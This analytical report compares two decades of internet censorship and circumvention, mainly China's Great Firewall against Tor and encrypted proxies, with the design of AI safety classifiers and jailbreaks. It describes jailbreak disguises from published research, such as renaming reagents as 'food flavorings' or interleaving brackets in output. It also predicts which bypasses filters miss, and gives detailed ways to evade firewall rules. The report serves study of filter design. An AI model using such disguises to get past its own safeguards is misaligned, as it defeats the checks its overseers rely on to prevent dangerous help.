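# What the record of internet censorship and circumvention predicts for AI safety filters

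## How censors and AI safety filters decide what to block

Internet censorship means blocking some of the traffic that crosses a network while letting the rest through. The censor is whoever does the blocking, usually a state, and circumvention means reaching the blocked material anyway. Companies that run AI models similarly screen what users send to a model and what the model sends back, and they block what they judge too dangerous, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer systems. Some users work hard to get past the screen, and a prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak.

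Censors have filtered the internet for more than twenty years and AI companies have filtered their models for only a few, so the record of censorship may hold some warnings for AI filters. This report compares how the two kinds of filter work and their drawbacks, not their merit. A state that hides news from its citizens and a company that withholds instructions for a nerve agent have different aims, even where their filters fail in the same way. The six censorship cases below each end with one prediction about AI filters. Later sections test those predictions against theory and the filters companies ran in 2025 and 2026.

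### Detection, blocking and two kinds of error

*Threat modeling and circumvention of Internet censorship* (Fifield, 2017) sets out a model of the censor that also applies well to AI safety filters. Fifield had spent five years studying censors and building tools for Tor, an anonymity network that many people use to get around censorship. His model starts with a user inside a network that the censor controls, trying to reach a destination outside it. The censor can read, alter, inject or drop any traffic on its network, but does not control the user's computer or the network beyond the border.

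A censor has to detect prohibited communications and then block them, for instance by cutting the connection at a router. An evader can therefore succeed either by avoiding detection or by resisting the block after being detected. Resisting the block can be easier than it sounds. In a 2006 case that Fifield recounts, Clayton and colleagues found that the Great Firewall, China's national filtering system, broke connections by injecting forged "reset" messages, which normally make a computer close the connection. Computers that ignored the forged messages stayed connected.

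Most circumvention targets detection, because any classifier makes mistakes. The censor may let through traffic it wanted to block (a false negative) or block traffic it wanted to allow (a false positive). A good disguise makes forbidden traffic harder to tell apart from allowed traffic, so the censor can catch more of the former only by blocking more of the latter.

*SoK* (Khattak, Elahi and colleagues, 2016), a survey of 73 circumvention systems, divides the censor's apparatus a little more finely, into a classifier, a cost function and a decision function. The classifier looks for telltale features, such as the many 586-byte packets that once identified Tor, and labels the traffic with some rate of error. The cost function compares those error rates with the amount of leakage and wrongful blocking that the censor will tolerate, and the decision function picks the response. Separating tolerance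 for error from the classifier is useful because it explains how two censors with identical equipment may block quite different things.

Besides errors, *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) lists spending on equipment and staff, and the loss of reputation and trust, as drawbacks for the censor. Because equipment is expensive, censors can rarely afford to examine every connection closely. Many therefore run a quick check on every connection and analyze only the interesting ones in depth.

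### Collateral damage, and why nothing is unblockable

A censor could stop all circumvention by switching off the network. It usually doesn't, because the network supports commerce, keeps offices working and keeps the public from getting angry. Researchers use the term collateral damage for what a censor loses when its blocking hits things it would rather allow. Fifield counts only harm that the censor itself feels. If blocking one website takes down a hundred others, the censor can ignore the loss when those sites are in a foreign language and nobody in the country visits them, but not when officials need them for their work.

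The standard example is GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, including the code of circumvention tools. According to *GitHub blocked in China*, by the censorship-monitoring group GreatFire, the Great Firewall began resetting connections to parts of the site on about January 18, 2013, and extended the block to the main address a day later. South China Morning Post's *Programmers angry over blocking of GitHub code-sharing site* describes the loudest outcry from programmers since Google closed its Chinese search service in 2010, and quotes a former head of Google China among the critics. The site was back by January 23. The censor had a reason to relent because the block kept programmers at Chinese companies from working. The block also cut GitHub off from its fourth-largest source of visitors, according to The Next Web's *GitHub partially unblocked in China following public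 outcry from local developers* (2013), but that loss fell on GitHub and put no pressure on the censor.

The authorities could only block all of GitHub or none of it, because the site encrypted all its traffic. GreatFire's *China, GitHub and the man-in-the-middle* explains that the Firewall could see that someone was using GitHub but not which page they had open. GreatFire concluded that the site "may just be too important to block." Three days after access returned, somebody used a forged security certificate to intercept GitHub connections in China for about an hour. GreatFire speculated that this was a way to target particular pages without blocking the whole site.

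Nobody outside the censorship apparatus can be sure why it relented, but in 2017 Fifield gave the same explanation for why China had never blocked GitHub for more than a few days. China's tolerance still has limits. When GreatFire last tested its own GitHub page from mainland China, on November 26, 2026, the page counted as reachable "sometimes", with interference in one of the last three conclusive tests, though that is a small sample.

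Governments also cause this kind of damage by accident. On November 6, 2026, Indonesians had trouble reaching GitHub for about four hours (Prayoga, 2026, *Akses GitHub Sempat Lumpuh 4 Jam, Komdigi*). A government agency had asked the communications ministry to act against an internet address it suspected of carrying malware attacks. The ministry blocked the address, found that GitHub used it too, and lifted the block. The ministry was trying to protect network security, but a censor that blocks by address runs the same risk.

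It is more accurate to describe a circumvention tool by what blocking it would require than to call it "unblockable." Fifield proposes the form "to block X, the censor would have to do Y," where Y does the censor some harm that some censors can tolerate and others can't. This applies even to total shutdowns, since a government that gains little from the internet loses little by turning it off. Fifield cites an estimate by West that 81 shutdowns in 19 countries during 2015 and 2016 cost $2.4 billion in economic output, a loss the governments accepted, though only for limited periods. A tool's designers are guessing how much harm a particular censor will tolerate, and they may guess wrong. They may also not find out for a while, because almost any tool, even a badly flawed one, works as long as so few people use it that the censor doesn't bother to block it.

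### Addresses, contents and two disguises

A censor can recognise forbidden traffic by its address or by its content. To detect by address, the censor checks identifiers of the communicating parties, such as IP addresses, domain names or email accounts. To detect by content, it checks what they send for signs such as a banned keyword or the distinctive pattern of a circumvention program. The two methods overlap in practice because internet protocols are layered, and an address in one layer is carried as content in another. In Fifield's experience, detection by address is harder to defeat.

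Users usually get around a blocked address with a proxy, an intermediary that passes traffic between them and the destination. The proxy needs an address that the censor has not blocked, and it has to hide both the contents of the connection and its real destination. The censor therefore looks for proxies, and it has an advantage because ordinary users must be able to find them and the censor can pose as an ordinary user.

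How evaders disguise content depends on what the censor blocks by default. A blacklist allows everything except what the censor has listed or can recognise as forbidden, so evaders only need to make their traffic resemble nothing in particular. Some tools do this by encrypting every byte, including the opening ones that would normally identify the program, so that the stream looks like random noise. A whitelist blocks such a stream, because it allows only what the censor has listed or can recognise as permitted. Evaders then have to imitate something permitted, and researchers have built tools that pass data off as a Skype video call, or turn it into sound and send it over an internet phone line.

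Imitation can work against both blacklists and whitelists, but it is difficult to do well. The copy has to match the original even in how it responds to errors, and any difference gives the censor a feature to look for. Even a perfect copy only helps if the censor is reluctant to block the original. Fifield observed that by 2017 imitation had attracted much of the research, while random-looking tools had most of the users. This fits with most censors having reason to avoid whitelists, which tend to cause more collateral damage than blacklists. In practice, censors mix blacklists and whitelists, and tools mix imitation and randomness, as Tor's successive disguises show.

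### The same parts in an AI safety filter

AI models learn during training to refuse some requests. A safety filter is a separate system around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the basic layout, which has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it and, after every token (a word or piece of a word), estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer. Both classifiers are language models trained on artificial examples, which another model writes to fit a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is permitted. The rules allow explaining school chemistry, for instance, but not purifying restricted chemicals.

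The company trades one error for the other when it sets the threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer forbidden requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most test jailbreaks while holding false positives under fixed limits. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra blocking on longer conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs. These limits serve the same purpose as the cost function in Khattak and colleagues' scheme, because in both cases someone decides beforehand how much wrongful blocking is acceptable.

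Safety filters can vary widely in how much they block. An early prototype classifier, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version, covering only chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. It had better rules and training as well as new thresholds, so a company can also reduce the trade-off between robustness and unnecessary refusals by improving the classifier.

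Wrong blocks frustrate an AI company's customers, and filtering also takes computing. The later version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead as censors do, by screening in two stages. A small classifier checks everything, and a larger one examines only what the small one flags, about a tenth of the traffic in one test. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal. The paper also replaces the separate input classifier with one that reads the answer together with the question.

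Instead of refusing a blocked request, an AI system can pass it to a less capable model, an arrangement known as fallback. Censors can similarly slow a connection down without cutting it, which Khattak and colleagues consider especially useful to a censor that cannot reliably distinguish forbidden traffic from other traffic. Fallback makes each false positive less harmful, so a company can tolerate more of them.

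Anthropic accepted more false positives with Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of very probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose so that the filter misses fewer harmful ones. The company reasoned that a single misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports one odd result of this policy, that the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a downgrade.

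In censorship terms, most AI filters are blacklists, since they let through whatever the classifier does not recognise as forbidden. A safety margin as wide as Fable 5's at launch brings the filter close to a whitelist within one subject. AI filters mainly examine content, but the user's account is a counterpart to the address that censors can check. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for two of its other models, mentions that the company considers "account trust signals".

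### The path of a request

The two-stage design and the rules on that help page suggest that a request is handled roughly as follows. Someone asks what a raised liver value on a blood test means. The small classifier scores the question, along with any files or search results the model reads. The score is low, so the model begins to answer. Scoring continues as the model answers, nothing crosses the threshold, and the user never learns about the check. If the small classifier had flagged the question by mistake, the larger one would probably have cleared it, also without the user noticing.

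If someone asks plainly for help making a dangerous virus spread more easily, both classifiers flag the request and the system blocks it before the model writes anything. If the harm had become apparent only partway through the answer, the system would have stopped the answer there. On Opus 5.5, the system then sends a biology request like this to the older Opus 5, and the user sees a notice that the model has changed. Opus 5 has its own safeguards and may also refuse. The system blocks some other requests, such as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, without sending them to a second model.

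A determined evader would disguise the request. Cunningham and colleagues saw attackers persuade a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which imitates permitted content. They also describe an attack in which the model prints its answer with brackets between the letters, which is more like the circumvention tools that make traffic look like noise. Sharma and colleagues had already trained their input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code, so the attempt at disguise is itself forbidden. Forbidden content can also get through after the filter detects it, as with circumvention tools that resist blocking. One of their testers seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a whole class of forbidden requests, but the classifier had flagged the answers correctly and a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through afterwards.

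The parallel between internet censorship and AI safety filters is weakest at the receiving end. Nearly all circumvention relies on a collaborator outside the censor's network, typically whoever runs the proxy, who knows how to undo the disguise. In a jailbreak, only the model receives the disguised message, so the disguise has to be one that the model can interpret but the classifier can't. The company can also read both sides of the conversation unencrypted, which a censor facing encrypted traffic usually cannot do.

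## China against Tor, 2008 to 2015

The contest between China's Great Firewall and Tor is unusually well documented because Tor's developers discuss blocking publicly on a blog, mailing lists and a bug tracker. Tor, which started in 2003, sends a user's traffic through several volunteer-run servers called relays, so a censor sees only a connection to the first one. An informal study had already ranked China third among countries by number of Tor users when two of Tor's developers wrote *Design of a blocking-resistant anonymity system* (Dingledine and Mathewson, 2006).

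### The website, the relays and the bridges

China began blocking Tor in 2008, starting with its website. According to *Towards Grounding Censorship Circumvention in Empiricism* (Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues, 2016), the firewall searched web requests for the site's name and reset any connection where it appeared. Tor's developers put up copies of the site at other addresses and sent out the program by email. *How China Is Blocking Tor* (Winter and Lindskog, 2012) found that a user in China could load the official site by typing "https" instead of "http", which encrypted the part of the request that the firewall was reading.

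The relays were also easy to block, because the Tor program has to download a public list of them from a few directory servers, and a censor can download the same list. The Tor Project's *Tor partially blocked in China* reported that China blocked the directory servers and about 80% of the public relays on September 25, 2009. Dingledine (2009), in *Tor partially blocked in China; change your relay's IP address?*, linked the timing to the October 1 national holiday, which marked 60 years of Communist rule that year.

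Tor had prepared for this in 2007 by introducing bridges, relays that do not appear on the public list. Within a week of the block, bridge use in China rose about 70-fold. The Tor Project's *Picturing Tor censorship in China* estimated that more than 10,000 people were then using bridges.

A Tor bridge is useful only to someone who knows its address. Tor gave out addresses through a web page and by email to people with Gmail accounts. Each applicant received only a few addresses, and got the same ones on asking again. China got around this limit by posing as many applicants. *Ten ways to discover Tor bridges* (Dingledine, 2011) reports that China defeated the web channel in September 2009 and the Gmail channel in March 2010. In February 2010, *Tor in China* (Lewman, 2010), written for the Tor Project, reported that bridges seemed to work fine and that the censor appeared to update its blocks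 quarterly. A month later, the number of bridge users had fallen by more than two thirds. In *Drop Tor users via bridges by over 2/3*, Lewman (2010) agreed with a correspondent who suspected that the censor had collected addresses for some time and then blocked them together.

Tor also had few bridges. In October 2011 it was giving out 176 through the web page and 201 through Gmail, which left 165 for other routes such as social networks. Dingledine (2011), in *Strategies for getting more bridge addresses*, reported that passing addresses along through personal connections was working best. He had originally aimed to have too many bridges for a censor to learn them all, but now thought Tor needed to add new addresses faster than the censor could block the old ones.

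### Active probing

On October 4, 2011, a user in China reported that even unpublished bridges stopped working after a few minutes. The firewall could now discover bridges without a list of their addresses.

That December, Wilde, an engineer at the security firm Team Cymru, worked out how the firewall detected Tor, as described in *Knock Knock Knockin' on Bridges' Doors*. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it first sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and Tor's list was different from any other program's. The firewall watched for that list. When it appeared, computers in China connected to the same server at the next quarter hour and tried to start a Tor session. In the cases users had reported in October, a successful attempt led to a block soon afterwards. Wilde found that a small change to the list prevented these probes.

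This practice is called active probing. Winter and Lindskog triggered it by sending fake Tor greetings from China to a bridge in Singapore, and collected 3,295 probes in 17 days. About half came from a single address. Nearly all the others came from addresses that appeared only once, so a bridge could not protect itself by blocking known addresses. In 2015, a larger study by Ensafi, Fifield and colleagues, *Examining How the Great Firewall Discovers Hidden Circumvention Servers*, found that the firewall no longer held its probes until the quarter hour.

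Probing suits a censor who worries about collateral damage. As Fifield points out, the first check can be fairly inaccurate, because the probe then clears any innocent server the check had flagged by mistake. The censor also seems to have wanted its blocks to stay accurate. When Winter and Lindskog made a blocked bridge unreachable to the probers, the firewall lifted the block after about 12 hours.

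### Four disguises

Tor's developers responded first with small changes that made its connections less distinctive, and then with protocols that disguise the whole connection. One series of these, obfs2 through obfs4, makes the traffic look like random bytes.

Tor released obfs2 in February 2012, after Iran blocked Tor connections. It sends an encryption key, then uses it to scramble everything that follows. Anyone who knows the format can read the key and unscramble the traffic, but at the time censors were looking for fixed patterns, and obfs2 had none. China began probing for obfs2 servers in January 2013.

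The next version, obfs3, became available that same month. It uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which two computers agree on a key that an eavesdropper cannot work out. A censor could no longer identify the traffic with certainty just by watching, but it could still connect to a suspected server and check whether the server supported obfs3. China was doing so by July 2013 according to Tschantz and colleagues, or by August according to Fifield. Most users did not receive obfs3 until 2014, after this probing had begun.

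ScrambleSuit, which reached users in 2014, requires a secret that users receive with the bridge's address. The server does not respond to probers who lack the secret, so they cannot confirm that it is a bridge. ScrambleSuit also varies the size and timing of packets from one bridge to the next, so a profile of one bridge is little help in finding others. The last of the series, obfs4, shipped in the standard Tor Browser in April 2015. It kept these features, made the cryptography more efficient, and closed a gap that would have let a censor intercept a connection and impersonate each side to the other.

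China responded to obfs4 by going back to collecting addresses. It had no filter that could catch the traffic itself until 2021, when it introduced the one described in the next section.

### What censors did and what researchers prepared for

Tschantz and colleagues examined whether designers of circumvention tools test them against the attacks that censors use. To identify those attacks, they gathered 747 posts from Tor's blog and 13,337 reports from its bug tracker, dated from December 2007 to March 2015. They trained a classifier on 20 items they already knew described censorship, and it found 16 more. They also used 31 earlier measurement studies. To learn which attacks designers considered, they read 55 documents about circumvention approaches, 33 of them academic papers, and listed the attacks discussed in each.

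Real censors' attacks differed from those in the academic papers in three ways. Real censors attacked channels while users were finding them or setting them up, for example by collecting bridge addresses or by reading Tor's list of encryption methods. The papers focused more on detection during use, such as spotting an odd distribution of packet sizes over a long session. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that censors prefer the set-up because it looks much the same for every user and comes early, so they don't have to watch a connection for long.

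Censors also used tests that required few resources. They searched passing traffic for a simple feature, or sent a probe when it suited them. The survey found no censor that altered live traffic to see how a suspected tool would react, although researchers had shown in the laboratory that this could work.

The last difference between the attacks in the research papers and real censorship is what happens when a packet is lost. Suppose a tool imitates a Skype call but leaves out a control message that Skype always sends. A censor could block every call that lacks the message, but networks lose packets and monitoring equipment misses them, so the censor would also block some genuine calls. Many of the attacks in the research papers carried this risk. Real censors mostly looked for something that only the forbidden traffic contains. If they miss that packet, a Tor user gets through, but no allowed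 traffic is blocked.

The survey is biased toward Tor, since most other tools publish much less about how censors block them. Its account of lost packets is also less certain than the rest, because field reports often left out how an attack worked. Where several versions were plausible, the authors assumed one that would err toward letting traffic through. Still, these choices don't easily explain the overall mismatch. *Censorship Arms Race*, a shorter forerunner by Afroz, Fifield and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the survey, reported that only one of 15 research systems that hid a user's data inside permitted content had come into practical use.

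### Popularity brings blocking

Any tool works while hardly anyone uses it (see the previous section), but two launches in 2013 suggest that this protection can end quickly. VPN Gate, a network of volunteer proxies, opened in March and soon had more than 5,000 users in China. The firewall blocked its website and its central list of servers three days after the launch. Later that year Lantern, another proxy network, grew from 200 Chinese users to 10,000 in two weeks. China soon blocked its website and network, and only a few users could still connect.

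The censor was copying VPN Gate's server list every day to block it, so VPN Gate's operators mixed in the addresses of important machines unrelated to circumvention, including Microsoft's servers for Windows updates. According to Fifield, the firewall stopped blocking the list for two days, then started again after the censor added a check that each address belonged to a VPN Gate server.

Tschantz and colleagues only presume that popularity caused these blocks, and its effect is difficult to separate from that of publicity. VPN Gate made its list public, and a bridge that many people know about is also easier for a censor to find. The Tor Project's *China blocking Tor* noted that the firewall had begun with some of the more popular bridges, which fits either explanation. The distinction may not matter much to an evader, since a tool can rarely gain many users without becoming public.

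Tschantz and colleagues report that bridges shared privately by word of mouth stayed open for a time after the censor had blocked the publicly distributed ones. That advantage disappeared in October 2011 for bridges that used undisguised Tor, because the firewall could recognise the protocol and so detect a bridge without already having its address. Keeping a bridge private therefore helps only if the censor can't identify it from its traffic.

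### How long the censor takes

Fifield, Lynn Tsai and Qi Zhong measured how fast China blocked bridges that were very easy to find. Tor Browser comes with a few default bridges, whose addresses are in its public source code. More than 90% of bridge users use one of these. Many of the default bridges stayed open, though a designer would reasonably expect every censor to block them at once.

From December 2015 to January 2017, a script on a computer in China tried to connect to each default bridge every 20 minutes. A second computer in the United States did the same, so that the researchers could tell a blocked bridge from one that had broken down. Almost all the bridges used obfs4, so the censor could not have found them by active probing. The researchers also recorded when each new address became public. It appeared first in a ticket on Tor's bug tracker, then in the source code, then usually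 in a test version, and finally in a release for ordinary users.

China blocked the first six batches of new bridges 7, 2, 18, 10, 35 and 6 days after their public release. In one case, the block came 57 days after the address first appeared in a ticket. At the time, China's firewall could find and block a secret bridge within minutes if the bridge used a protocol the firewall could probe for.

Bridges in the same batch were usually blocked within the same 20 minutes. *Detecting Censor Detection* (2017), a paper on the experiment, concludes from this that the censor loads new addresses into the firewall in groups. When the censor blocked the other bridges in September 2016, it missed one that was offline and another that was working normally. Fifield suspects that someone was running each new Tor Browser and noting which addresses it contacted, a method that would miss any bridge the browser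 did not reach.

In October 2016, China started to block addresses that were in the source code but not yet in any release. It left one address open while the line containing it was disabled, then blocked it four days after the developers enabled the line. Meanwhile, a few bridges that came only with Tor's Android app stayed open for more than eight months, even though their addresses were just as public. The firewall blocked them only when it began to block every port on an address instead of single ports. Apparently the censors needed a separate procedure for each source of addresses and had not built one for the app.

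The researchers kept one more obfs4 bridge completely secret, and China never blocked it. This is only limited evidence that secrecy prevents blocking, because the bridge was a control with no ordinary users whose traffic might have drawn attention. In Iran, where the test ran for about six months, the researchers found no blocking of default bridges, although Iran had blocked other parts of Tor before.

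### Was the chase inevitable?

Tschantz and colleagues, like many others, call this history a cat-and-mouse game. Fifield, who worked on their survey, does not think it had to be one. He attributes the cycle to a poor understanding of censors. Designers release a flawed tool, the censor blocks it once it becomes popular, and the designers start again with a tool that has similar flaws. A tool built on a realistic model of the censor could stay unblocked even after becoming popular, because blocking it would have consequences the censor is not willing to accept.

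Tor's record partly supports Fifield. In 2011, Dingledine and Wilde were both discussing passwords for bridges as a defense against probing. Tor still released obfs2 and obfs3 without passwords, and China defeated both by probing. Simple probing did not work against the later ScrambleSuit and obfs4, because they required a secret. Fifield's preferred example is domain fronting, discussed in its own section below, which hides traffic behind web services that a censor needs.

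A flawed tool can be worth releasing if the censor is slow to respond. The simple scrambling in obfs2 held off China's probes for almost a year. When Iran was blocking Tor by the unusual lifetime of its security certificates, Tor switched to a less unusual lifetime, which Iran took about 18 months to notice. But after Iran blocked most commercial VPNs in March 2013, users were complaining within two months that the more sophisticated replacements had failed too. Tschantz and colleagues write that researchers do not understand how quickly censors respond. Without knowing that, nobody can say whether Tor's step-by-step approach was a mistake or a reasonable use of limited time.

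Later events also support a modest version of Fifield's claim. Better models of the censor seem to have closed off particular attacks for good and made the next ones harder, but they did not end the contest. The 2021 filter detected obfs4 without probing, and *Advancing Obfuscation Strategies to Counter China's Great Firewall* (2025) still describes an arms race that demands continual refinement.

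### The prediction

The record predicts that AI safety filters will stop bypasses that are public and popular but miss many that stay private. A company can train its classifier on jailbreaks that circulate on a forum, much as China collected addresses from Tor's web page. If the parallel holds, popular jailbreaks should stop working within days or weeks of becoming public, with occasional long delays when nobody at the company has set up a way to collect them. A jailbreak that one person keeps private gives the company no examples to train on, but the filter may still recognise it if it closely resembles a known one, as the firewall recognised unpublished bridges in 2011. AI companies may also find a larger share of private bypasses than China did, because they can read the conversations in which people use them.

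## China's filters for encrypted traffic, 2021 to 2025

For about a year before November 2021, Chinese users had proxy tools that the firewall seemed unable to block. Shadowsocks and VMess encrypt every byte they send, as obfs4 does, and their developers had made the servers resistant to the censor's probes. Then the firewall began to recognise the traffic just by watching it, without probing the servers. On November 6, users reported that their servers had stopped working, and two days later a developer of Outline, a program built on Shadowsocks, saw its use in China drop suddenly.

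Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) worked out the rules by experiment in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*. They rented servers in China and the United States, sent made-up packets from one country to the other, and recorded which ones caused a block. Blocks were easy to see because, after one began, the firewall dropped everything from that client to the same port of that server for up to three minutes. Because blocking was intermittent, the researchers sent each packet up to 25 times before concluding that the firewall allowed it.

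### Five ways to be exempt

Random-looking traffic has no fixed pattern, but randomness is unusual in the first packet of a connection. Most programs start with something orderly, such as readable text or a header full of zeros. Even TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web pages, starts with an unencrypted message. The censor could therefore list some signs of ordinary traffic and block whatever had none of them, without needing a description of the forbidden traffic. This makes the filter a very permissive whitelist.

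Wu and colleagues inferred five exemptions, all of which concern the first packet of data from the user's computer. A byte consists of eight bits, each either 0 or 1, and a "set" bit is a 1. The firewall lets the connection continue if any of these conditions holds:

- The packet averages 3.4 or fewer set bits per byte, or 4.6 or more.
- Its first six bytes are all printable characters, meaning unaccented letters, digits, punctuation marks or spaces.
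- More than half of its bytes are printable characters.
- It contains more than 20 printable characters in a row.
- It begins like TLS or like HTTP, the protocol for unencrypted web pages.

The researchers found the bit-counting rule by sending 256 packets, each made of a different byte value repeated 100 times. Forty triggered a block, and all 40 used a byte with exactly four set bits. The other 30 bytes with four set bits are printable characters, which led the researchers to the rules that exempt text. Chinese characters were not exempt in either of the two encodings the researchers tried, perhaps because such characters rarely appear in a first packet or take too much work to recognise.

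The bit count catches nearly all random packets, though it misses more of the short ones. Each bit in a random byte is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the number of set bits averages 4, with a standard deviation of √(8 × ½ × ½), or about 1.41. For the average over a 200-byte packet, the standard deviation is 1.41/√200, or about 0.1. The edges of the blocked band, 3.4 and 4.6, are therefore six standard deviations from the mean, and about two random packets in a billion fall outside the band. At 50 bytes the standard deviation is 0.2, and about three packets in a thousand fall outside it.

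A random packet can also get through by chance under one of the other rules. For a 200-byte packet, by far the most likely way is for its first six bytes all to be printable. Of the 256 possible byte values, 95 are printable, so the chance of this is (95/256)⁶, or about one in 380. The five rules together still catch about 99.7% of random packets of that length. Ordinary traffic usually falls far outside the band. The greeting that one version of Google's Chrome browser sends, for example, averages 1.56 set bits per byte.

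These rules take little computation. The firewall examined only one packet per connection, so a connection whose first packet held a single printable character always got through. Wu and colleagues suggest that the exemption for TLS saves time, even though TLS greetings usually pass the bit count anyway. Comparing the first few bytes with a known pattern clears most connections before the firewall has to count anything. According to later slides by Wu and colleagues, 89% of the traffic matched TLS on a university network where they tested the rules.

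### Where and how often the censor used the rules

The 2021 filter blocked connections immediately, and in more than 99% of tests it sent no probe first. Without probing as a safeguard, any false positive blocked someone's connection.

To estimate how often the rules would block innocent traffic, Wu and colleagues ran them on copies of 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder. The rules flagged about 0.6%. Most of these were probably false positives, because few people on an American campus need a circumvention tool, and many of the flagged connections began with the same bytes, which random traffic would not. The rate may differ for traffic leaving China. But because so few connections belong to proxies, a censor that applied the rules everywhere with an error rate of this size would block mostly innocent traffic.

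The censor applied these filters to only a small share of internet addresses. In May 2022 the researchers sent random data from Beijing to web servers around the world, and 98% of the 5.5 million addresses with clear results were unaffected. The affected addresses belonged to companies that rent out virtual servers, such as DigitalOcean and Alibaba's American cloud, which someone setting up a private proxy would probably use. The filters largely left alone Akamai, Cloudflare and other large networks that deliver other companies' web pages and don't usually rent servers to individuals.

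Even at affected addresses, the firewall blocked only 26.3% of connections, apparently at random. Wu and colleagues suggest that it examined only about a quarter of connections, which would save computing and cut false positives by about three quarters. This sampling hardly helps someone using a proxy, because the chance that ten connections in a row get through is 0.737¹⁰, or about 5%, and the first block makes the proxy unreachable for minutes. But a program unrelated to circumvention that makes one odd-looking connection will usually succeed.

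The firewall also seems to have had limited capacity to maintain blocks. When the researchers triggered blocks on 500 ports of one server at once, about 40% of the blocks lasted only ten seconds.

### The tools' response

Rules this simple are easy to satisfy once somebody has published them. On January 13, 2022, Wu and colleagues sent a group of developers a fix that makes the first six bytes printable, or makes the first few look like TLS. It needed a small change to the user's program and none to the server, and three tools had adopted it by the next day. A more thorough fix, which followed in October, adds enough ones or zeros to push the average out of the blocked range, then shuffles all the bits in an order that only the client and server can reconstruct. This makes the packet at most about 18% larger.

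Wu and colleagues called their first fix a stopgap, because the censor could defeat it by skipping the opening bytes and testing the rest. But it was still working in February 2023, 13 months later. Outline's developers reported that the number of servers sending them statistics had doubled since they adopted a version of it.

The blocking ended on March 15, 2023. Wu and colleagues note that the filter had appeared two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee and disappeared two days after the close of the legislative session that re-elected Xi Jinping as president. The censor may accept more collateral damage at politically sensitive times, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the filter also ran through the 16 months in between. Evasion may have mattered as much, because as users moved to tools that satisfied the filter's exemptions, innocent connections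 would have made up a growing share of what it blocked.

### A filter that has to decrypt

Counting bits takes almost no computation. A filter that China introduced on April 7, 2024 needs much more for each connection, and it shows what happens when a censor lacks the computing power to do all the checking it wants.

The filter targets QUIC, a newer protocol that carried over 30% of web requests in 2024 by one estimate. QUIC encrypts even its opening packet, which normally contains the name of the website. Anyone watching can still work out the key and read the name, because the key comes from a published constant and a number sent unencrypted in the same packet. But a censor has to repeat this for every new connection.

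Zohaib, Zao and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, confirmed that the firewall checks the server name (SNI) in QUIC connections nationwide. If the name is on its blocklist, the firewall drops the user's further packets to that port on the server for three minutes.

To save work, the firewall tries to read only the first packet of each exchange. It also skips any packet whose source port number is no higher than its destination port number. User programs normally pick high ports and servers normally listen on low ones, so this rule mostly skips packets sent by servers. In one hour of traffic on an American university network, Zohaib and colleagues found that the rule excluded about 70% of packets using UDP, the transport on which QUIC runs, but kept 92% of QUIC opening packets.

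The firewall still could not decrypt every QUIC opening when traffic was heavy. During a week of tests from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou in November 2024, it blocked the largest share of forbidden connections in the early morning and the smallest during the day, when more people are online. Zohaib and colleagues then overloaded it on purpose, sending up to 1.5 million packets a second past it and setting them to expire before they reached anyone's computer. The more QUIC openings they sent, the more forbidden connections got through, and at 1.2 million a second more than 60% did. Random data of the same size, sent at the same rates, had no such effect, so the bottleneck was decryption rather than traffic volume. Ordinary connections kept working while the firewall was overloaded.

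The shortcuts also opened several ways around the filter. A user's program could send one meaningless packet before the real opening, or split the website's name between packets, which the firewall didn't reassemble. Four circumvention tools had added the splitting by June 2025. Some splitting also happened by accident. In September 2024 Chrome's opening messages began to grow too large for one packet, and in April 2025 Firefox began splitting the name by default, a feature its developers had built before they heard from the researchers. A crude test can therefore lose accuracy when ordinary traffic changes, even if nobody is trying to evade it.

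A more serious flaw let outsiders make the firewall block traffic between two computers that had never exchanged anything forbidden. One packet is enough to trigger a block, and its sender can forge the return address. When Zohaib and colleagues tried this on their own machines, 17 of 32 locations around the world lost most of their contact with a server in Guangzhou. They warned that an attacker could use the method to cut China off from the foreign servers that look up internet addresses. After they reported the flaw to China's computer emergency response team in early 2025, the firewall stopped reacting to QUIC packets from abroad, but they report that the attack still worked from inside the country.

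### The leaked equipment

On September 11, 2025, more than 500 GB of source code, work logs and internal messages leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese supplier of censorship equipment, and an associated research laboratory. The leak revealed some of how the firewall's makers built it, which outside tests cannot show. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* calls it the largest leak of internal documents in the firewall's history.

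Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, which the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes as a device that major telecom operators can install to scan, filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic. For *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (2026), Ablove, Walker and colleagues built the gateway's software from the leaked code, ran it, and matched some of its quirks to parts of the Great Firewall. But researchers know of three systems in the firewall that forge answers when someone looks up a forbidden website, and only one behaves like Geedge's code, as Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*. The leak therefore describes one supplier's equipment and may not describe the filters of 2021 and 2024.

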